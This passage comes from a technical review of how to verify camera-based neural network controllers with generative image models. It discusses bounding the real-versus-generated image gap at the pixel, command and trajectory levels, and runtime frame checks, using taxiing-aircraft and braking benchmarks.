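because the latent that works best at s′ is also available at s.

For the taxiing aircraft, suppose each of the two images changes by at most 2 per metre of sideways movement and 0.4 per degree of heading. A grid with steps of 10 centimetres and half a degree leaves every state within 5 centimetres and a quarter of a degree of a grid point. Sideways movement then adds at most 0.2 to the distance between the images, 0.1 from each, and heading adds at most another 0.2. If the largest distance on the grid is 0.6, the distance at any state in between is at most 1.0. Covering 20 metres and 20 degrees requires 201 × 41 = 8,241 frames.

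That covers one fixed scene. The picture also depends on the distance rolled along the runway, the sun and the weather, and each added quantity multiplies the number of frames. Ten positions along the runway and ten sun heights would bring the total to 824,100.

A verifier can compute L from the generator's weights, but nobody has a formula for K for a camera outdoors. Estimating K from pairs of neighbouring frames doesn't solve this, since the largest change in a sample may be smaller than the largest possible change. The assumption can also fail outright, because moving the camera a few centimetres may bring the sun out from behind a hangar and cause lens glare.

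## Carrying the bound into the safety proof

A measured gap between real and generated images helps a safety proof only if the verifier allows for it. The engineer can add the gap to the images, to the controller's commands or to the vehicle's path. Adding it later in the loop usually reduces the verifier's computation, but ties the measurement more closely to one controller and one set of runs.

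| Where the gap goes | What the tester measures | What the verifier enlarges | What makes the measurement out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Distance from a real frame to the nearest generated image | Every generated image, by ε | A new camera, generator or setting |
| Command | Difference between the commands on the real and generated images | Every interval of commands, by η | The same, or a retrained controller |
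| Path | Distance between a real run and a surrogate run | Every set of reachable states, by Δ | The same, or new dynamics or starting states |

### Around the images

The theorem of Ma and colleagues, described earlier, needs a proof that covers every image within ε of a generated one. This is easiest to verify when each pixel has its own interval, but converting a Euclidean distance to such intervals can admit many images that are farther away than ε. Suppose the measured tolerance for the taxi images is a Euclidean distance of 0.5. All of that error could fall on one pixel, so the smallest box containing every allowed image lets each of the 128 pixels move by 0.5 in either direction. If the error is spread evenly, each pixel is off by only 0.5/√128, or about 0.044.

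Suppose that turning any one pixel from black to white moves the estimated position by 10 centimetres, left or right depending on the pixel, and that these effects add up. An error of Euclidean length 0.5 can then shift the estimate by at most 0.57 metres, but an error within the box of ±0.5 can shift it by up to 6.4 metres. Under the taxi steering rule, an aircraft whose position estimate is constantly off by 6.4 metres settles 6.4 metres from the centreline, and the runway edge is 10 metres from the centreline. Narrowing the intervals to ±0.044 reduces the maximum shift to 0.57 metres.

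The tester should therefore search for the latent that minimises the largest error in any single pixel. This latent may differ from the one that minimises Euclidean distance, although the latter still gives a valid upper bound. For a ReLU generator, the new search is also slightly easier to solve exactly, because once the solver has fixed which hidden units are on, minimising the largest pixel error is a linear program.

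Pixels can have different tolerances too. Suppose 100 of the pixels show plain tarmac and are never off by more than 0.05, while the other 28 are off by up to 0.3. In the example above, a single tolerance of 0.3 allows a shift of 3.8 metres, and separate tolerances reduce this to 1.3 metres. To keep the statistical bound valid, the tester can use one set of frames to fix a typical error for each pixel, then score each frame in a second set by its largest ratio of actual to typical error. The ranked scores give a single factor, and multiplying each pixel's typical error by this factor gives its tolerance.

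Judging from published errors, the margins would have to be wide. Akinwande and colleagues measured a root mean square error of 0.186 for the released generator of the grey braking benchmark, with the latents at their centre. A frame's largest pixel error is at least as large as its root mean square error, so covering all their test frames at that latent would take intervals of at least ±0.186 around every pixel. Each interval would span more than a third of the grey scale. Searching the generator's tiny latent box would probably reduce the error only slightly. The existing proofs for this generator include no margin for this error.

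Without a margin, the joined generator and controller for the taxiing aircraft have four inputs, and the verifier can split their ranges into ever smaller boxes. Even a narrow margin adds 128 inputs, one for each pixel. Halving each pixel's interval once would produce 2^128 boxes, so the verifier has to split on hidden units instead or accept looser bounds.

Results from Geng and colleagues suggest how much a pixel margin could loosen the bounds, though they did not add one. They used several methods to compute bounds on the safety margin of the same surrogate systems. The simplest, interval bound propagation, treats pixels as if they vary independently. For balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), its interval was 0.695 wide on average, against 0.013 for a method that tracks linear dependence. A ±ε margin makes the pixels vary independently under any method. The comparison exaggerates the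 effect of such a margin, because interval bound propagation also ignores dependence in every other layer, and its intervals reflect the full range of images rather than a small ε. But pixel margins would add to the excess width of the reachable sets that comes from the generator and controller, which Geng and colleagues found was already 67% to 78% of the total on average. The equations of motion caused the rest.

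A bigger latent box, such as the one from Wong and Kolter's theorem, can narrow the margin, but sensor noise prevents it from reaching zero.

### A controller trained for the proof

Ma and colleagues train the controller so that the verifier's bounds grow slowly. The controller first learns to imitate a hand-tuned feedback rule. During further training, a verifier computes upper and lower bounds on how far the vehicle can stray over K steps, and the training reduces the size of those bounds. K grows as training proceeds, and the program trains more often on the starting states that are hardest to verify. A controller trained this way should also react less to small changes in the image, so a given ε should widen the range of its commands less.

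They tested the method on taxiing in X-Plane, lane following in CARLA, and lane following with a one-tenth-scale car in a physical miniature city. In all three, the generator has ten latents and produces grey images of 8 by 16 pixels. The vehicle must stay within a set distance of the lane's centre for K steps. For each setting they drew 2,000 starting states at random and counted those from which the verifier could prove this. If it succeeds for V of N states, then with confidence 1 − δ the share of all starting states that are safe is at least

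V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

With 2,000 states and 95% confidence, the subtraction is 3.0 percentage points, so the bound is 92.0% for a controller verified from 1,900 of the states and 97.0% for one verified from all 2,000. An exact binomial calculation would raise the second bound to 99.85%. Ma and colleagues report that their controllers had clearly higher bounds than those from three earlier methods for training safe controllers, with about the same driving performance.

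The subtraction allows for an unlucky draw of starting states but not for an error in ε, and a larger sample of starting states would not help with that error. The 2025 version of Ma and colleagues' paper gives no measured or assumed value of ε for any of the experiments, so readers can't tell from it how far the real images could be from the generated ones before the claim fails. The March 2026 version adds a simulated drone that has to avoid obstacles.

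The miniature car is the only case here where the missing value of ε would describe a physical camera. Ma and colleagues used all 400 of the car's labelled frames to fine-tune the generator. If they had held out 59 independent frames, the largest distance measured on those frames would have been a first estimate of ε.

The measured bound can be added to the bound on unproved starting states. A run can be unsafe only if the verifier failed to prove its starting state safe or if some frame in the run lies further than ε from the range. If at most 8% of starting states are unproved and at most 5% of runs contain such a frame, then at most 13% of runs are unsafe. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in the total is 90%. Both samples have to come from the conditions in which the vehicle will operate, the 5% bound on runs has to refer to whole runs of K steps, and the proof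 has to use the same ε.

### Around the commands

An engineer can avoid the extra pixel inputs by allowing for the gap in the command instead. In the taxi proof, this only requires widening each cell's interval of steering angles by η, the largest action error, and repeating the search over cells. The neural networks need no further analysis.

Measuring η is also easier than measuring a projection distance, because the command is a single number. The generator and controller are continuous, so if one latent gives a steering angle below the real one and another gives an angle above it, some latent between them matches it exactly. The tester therefore needs only the lowest and highest angles. Suppose the generated images at a given state give angles between 1.2 and 1.8 degrees. A real image that gives 1.5 degrees has a gap of zero, and one that gives 2.1 degrees has a gap of 0.3 degrees. The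 tester can also compare the real angle with the verifier's own interval for that cell, which may be wider, because the proof already allows for every angle in it.

If η is half a degree, a constant error of that size would leave the aircraft 0.68 metres from the centreline, where the steering rule cancels the error. An engineer can judge whether that distance is acceptable much more easily than they can judge a tolerance in pixels.

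A generator can also learn to keep η small. Geng and colleagues train theirs with two penalties. The first penalizes pixel errors, with more weight on pixels that strongly affect the controller's command. They find these pixels by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how much the command changes. The second penalizes the difference between the commands for the real and generated images, with a weight λ of 0.1. The table compares generators trained without and with the second penalty. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine must climb a hill. The path gap is the average difference between real and surrogate runs, as a share of each state variable's range.

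| Task | Image error (mean squared) | Mean action error | Path gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.0019 → 0.0019 | 0.038 → 0.014 | 0.46% → 0.80% |
| MountainCar | 0.0023 → 0.0029 | 0.248 → 0.018 | 3.05% → 0.07% |
| Pendulum | 0.0008 → 0.0008 | 0.018 → 0.013 | 0.12% → 0.08% |
| Braking | 0.0077 → 0.0080 | 0.026 → 0.025 | 5.28% → 4.45% |

On MountainCar, the images got slightly worse while the action error fell by a factor of more than 13. Anyone who compared the two generators by image error would have chosen the wrong one for this controller. The equations of motion explain why the path improved so much. Each step adds 0.001 times the command to the car's speed, and adds the speed to its position. If every command were wrong by 0.248 in the same direction, after 20 steps the speed would be off by 0.005 (3.5% of its range) and the position by 0.052 (2.9% of its range), ignoring the changing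 slope. With an error of 0.018, both would be off by less than 0.3% of their ranges.

The results on the other tasks are less clear. On CartPole, the action error fell but the path gap rose. In a second experiment, where Geng and colleagues varied λ, the same change in λ reduced the CartPole gap from 1.45% to 1.19%. Without the second penalty, the gap differed between the two experiments by about a percentage point, perhaps because separately trained networks differ. This difference is larger than the effect of the penalty in either experiment.

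The second experiment also shows that training can put too much weight on commands. At λ = 100, image errors were 2.8 to 10.8 times as large as at λ = 0, while action errors were only slightly smaller than at λ = 1. Geng and colleagues remark that the generator then fits the controller rather than the camera. After retraining the controller, the engineer would have to measure η again and perhaps retrain the generator too.

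These action errors are all averages, but a safety proof needs a limit on the error. An average of 0.018 could mean that 98% of frames have an error of 0.001 and the other 2% have an error of 0.85, on a throttle that runs from −1 to 1. The tester therefore has to rank the individual errors by size, as with projection distances, and use one near the top for η.

### Bounding perception error without a generator

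The taxiing and braking controllers first estimate the state from the image and then compute a command from the estimate. For such controllers, the tester can compare the estimate with the true state without the generator. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) does this with a conformal bound on the perception error. The verifier then works with the true state plus any error within the bound, so verification doesn't require images.

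The bound depends on the state because camera-based estimates are more accurate in some states than in others. Suppose the taxiing aircraft's position estimate is within 0.2 metres of the truth near the centreline but only within 1 metre near the runway's edge. A single 1-metre bound widens the steering interval by 0.74 degrees on each side, wherever the aircraft is. Using a separate bound for each region widens it by only 0.15 degrees on each side near the centreline, where the aircraft spends most of its time. Earlier methods used a separate bound for each time step, which helps less because some runs may be near the edge while others are near the centreline at the same time. On MountainCar, the state-dependent bounds gave significantly smaller reachable sets than the time-based ones.

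Someone still has to choose the boundaries between regions. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a genetic algorithm, which tries many divisions of the state space and recombines the best ones to get the tightest bounds. In two case studies, the results were less conservative than those of earlier methods. A tester who does this has to choose the regions on one set of frames and compute the final bounds on another. Bounds computed on the frames used to choose the regions would be too optimistic, as is a threshold chosen from 20 generators on the same frames.

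This approach makes large perception networks much less of a problem. Akinwande and colleagues tried three networks for estimating distance in the colour braking benchmark, each with the same generator and 10 GPU-hours:

| Perception network | Parameters | Mean error on test frames | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.384 m | 120 |
| Small attention | 112,000 | 0.383 m | 55 |
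| Released attention | 1.73 million | 0.166 m | 10 |

The network that estimates distance most accurately is the hardest to verify together with a generator. If the proof uses a bound on perception error instead, the verifier doesn't analyse the network, so the network's size would not matter and its accuracy would help.

Leaving out the generator also removes the question of whether it covers the camera's images, but the statistics then have to account for every effect of light, weather and scenery on the image. With a generator, the verifier checks every latent in the box at every state, including combinations of low sun and unlucky position that no test frame showed. A bound from sampled errors instead allows a stated share of frames to exceed it, and those frames may all occur at low sun.

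### Around the path

The last option is to let all the errors accumulate and measure the result. Run the real system and the surrogate system from the same starting state s₀, and let

D(s₀) = max over t of ‖sₜ − ŝₜ‖

where sₜ is the real state at step t and ŝₜ the surrogate one. The verifier has computed a set Rₜ that contains ŝₜ. If D(s₀) is at most Δ, the real state lies within Δ of Rₜ at every step. So if no unsafe state lies within Δ of any of the sets, the real run is safe. Unlike the proof for image margins, this argument needs no induction, because D already includes the effect of early errors on later images.

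The definition suits a generator that produces one image per state, so each start leads to a single surrogate run. If the generator also takes latents, each start leads to many surrogate runs, and the tester can instead measure how far the real run goes outside the sets Rₜ.

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took this route in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*. They derived a conformal bound on the gap between real and surrogate trajectories that holds with 95% probability, then enlarged the reachable sets by that amount. They report what they call recall before and after:

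| Task | Before enlargement | After enlargement |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.852 | 0.130 |
| MountainCar | 0.964 | 0.941 |
| Pendulum | 0.929 | 0.646 |

This recall describes the verifier's verdicts, not which images the generator can produce. The paper gives no formula for it and is inconsistent about which errors are false positives and which are false negatives. The most natural reading is the share of truly safe starting sets that the verifier confirms as safe. If so, the verifier confirmed about 85 of every 100 safe sets on CartPole before the enlargement and 13 afterwards. On MountainCar, the bound barely reduced recall.

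They enlarged only the set for the final step. That is enough for a claim about where a run ends, but a pole can tip past its limit at step 10 and return within it by step 20. A claim that the pole never tips too far requires enlarging the set at every step, which could only lower the number of confirmed starts further.

Geng and colleagues dropped the enlargement from the later version of their work, including its appendix. They say their certificates hold only for the surrogate system, and they leave a statistical bound on the trajectory gap to future research. The later version does report average gaps over runs from 20 starting states, which are the path gaps in the earlier table. Twenty independent runs would be just enough for a 95% conformal bound, which would be the largest of the 20 gaps. An average over steps and runs can't serve as that bound.

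Such a bound may also add little to what the test runs already show. To collect 59 gaps, the tester must let the real vehicle drive 59 runs under its own controller, and will see whether each run was safe. If all 59 were safe, the same arithmetic already gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of future runs from the same source will be safe, without a generator or verifier. Enlarging the reachable sets by the largest gap gives the same two percentages at best.

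The proof can add information about particular starts. If only two of the 59 runs began near the runway's edge, the tests provide little evidence about starting there. The proof may show that the surrogate is safe from every such start with a two-metre margin, which is useful to anyone willing to assume that the gap near the edge is not much larger than elsewhere. Image distances add more, because a person can drive while the camera records, and the frames remain useful after someone retrains the controller.

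### Evidence that results carry over

The most direct check on a finished proof would be to start the real vehicle in cells that the verifier proved safe and see whether its path stays inside the computed sets. A second check would be to start it in states from which the surrogate crashes. Most published studies don't report either check.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz and colleagues compare X-Plane frames from several points along an aircraft's trajectory with the nearest generated image for each. The images from the supervised generator, which the proof uses, match closely. This shows that suitable images exist along one path in the simulator. The comparison covers only images, though, and a small mismatch in them could still build up into a large difference in the aircraft's position.

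Akinwande and colleagues come closer to measuring behaviour by feeding real and generated frames to the perception network and plotting its estimates against the true state. They plot the median and a band containing the middle half of the estimates. The estimates for the frames most likely to cause a crash fall outside this band.

Geng and colleagues compare whole runs of their surrogate with runs of the real system. In the three simple control tasks, where the image depends only on the state, the average gap was at most 0.8% of the state range. In the CARLA braking task, which had the most realistic images, the gap was far larger, at 4.45%. A GAN with latents did only slightly worse on that task, at 5.26%. Even in this task, the "real" run used stored frames chosen by distance to the obstacle.

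The miniature car experiment by Ma and colleagues comes closest to hardware evidence. They report that their training preserved the car's driving performance over 100 random starts of 200 steps in each setting, but they don't compare the car's measured path with the sets that the verifier computed. The driving results support the controller but don't show whether the generator covered the frames that the car's camera took.

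Akinwande and colleagues cite Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, to support the claim that failures transfer from world models to real systems. The paper presents its world model as a way to detect failures of two-armed robots while they work. The citation is weak support for transfer because detecting a real failure with a world model is different from finding a failure inside the model and reproducing it on a robot.

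Anyone who tries to reproduce crashes has to choose the starting states carefully. In the braking benchmark, full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second squared, according to the constants that Akinwande and colleagues list. From about 32% of the state space, the car is too close and too fast to stop even with full braking from the first moment. They found crashes in 3,464 cells with the grey generator, and roughly 3,200 of those cells are in this region. We could learn about the images only from CARLA crashes that start in the remaining few hundred cells, where a better controller or a better image might have saved the car.

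### Checking each frame during the run

The vehicle can check whether each frame is within ε of the range instead of assuming it. After each frame, a program searches for a generated image within ε of that frame. If it finds one, the vehicle carries out the controller's command. Otherwise, the vehicle switches to a fallback, such as stopping.

Every image before the first rejected frame is within ε of one generated at the same state, so by the usual induction the vehicle is still in the reachable sets when that frame arrives. If the verifier also shows that the fallback is safe from every state in those sets, the whole run is safe whatever images the camera produces. The statistical bound then becomes a prediction of how often the vehicle will stop, rather than of how often the proof will fail to apply. If the training images included no snow, snow would cause many stops but no accidents,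 as long as the fallback works in snow.

The search's speed matters more than its accuracy. A search that misses a good match causes an unnecessary stop, but it never lets a bad frame through as long as it stays in the latent box. The taxi controller issues one command a second, but the braking car issues 20, so its search has 50 milliseconds to find a match. An encoder followed by a few steps of descent might be fast enough for a small generator.

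Knowing the state is the harder requirement. The search has to hold the state fixed, or it would miss faults such as the turned camera, but during a run the vehicle uses the camera because it doesn't know its state exactly. It therefore needs a second source of position and heading, such as a satellite receiver and a compass, with a known limit on their errors. The program can then accept a frame only if it is within ε of the range at every state consistent with their readings and that limit. If the instruments are poor, the program rejects nearly every frame, because images from states a metre apart differ too much. The check is worth having when the instruments are accurate enough to avoid this but not accurate enough to steer by alone, or when they are good but may drop out.

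False alarms cause unplanned stops. The taxi benchmark follows the aircraft for 16 seconds at one frame a second, so if 0.1% of ordinary frames lie beyond ε, up to 1.6% of runs will end in an unplanned stop. For a run of 320 frames, a little over five minutes, the figure is at most 32%. Raising ε reduces the stops but widens the margin in the proof. Stopping only after three bad frames in a row would also reduce them, but the proof would have to allow for any command on the first two.

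The fallback also needs room. If the aircraft is rolling at 5 metres per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared and holds its heading, it travels another 12.5 metres before stopping. If it was pointing 10 degrees away from the centreline, it also moves 2.2 metres sideways, so the verifier has to show that an aircraft with that heading never comes within 2.2 metres of the runway's edge. In the braking benchmark, a car at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop. A check that first rejects a frame at 15 metres is therefore too late, unless the proof already rules out the car being that close at that speed. On a real road, braking hard for a false alarm can also cause a rear-end collision, which neither benchmark includes.

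Ward and colleagues' detector is easier to run, and it has worked with real robots. They train a world model on normal operation, using a pretrained network from Nvidia to compress the camera images. The model's uncertainty is low for inputs like those in training and higher for the unusual inputs that accompany failures, so they can use it to distinguish normal operation from failure while the robot is running. Their data include labelled normal and failed attempts at handling cables in a data centre. Applying such a score to a taxiing aircraft requires no state estimate or search for a nearest image, but low uncertainty doesn't guarantee that a frame is within ε of the range. An engineer could use the score to stop the vehicle in strange conditions, but would still need the measured bound for the frames that pass.
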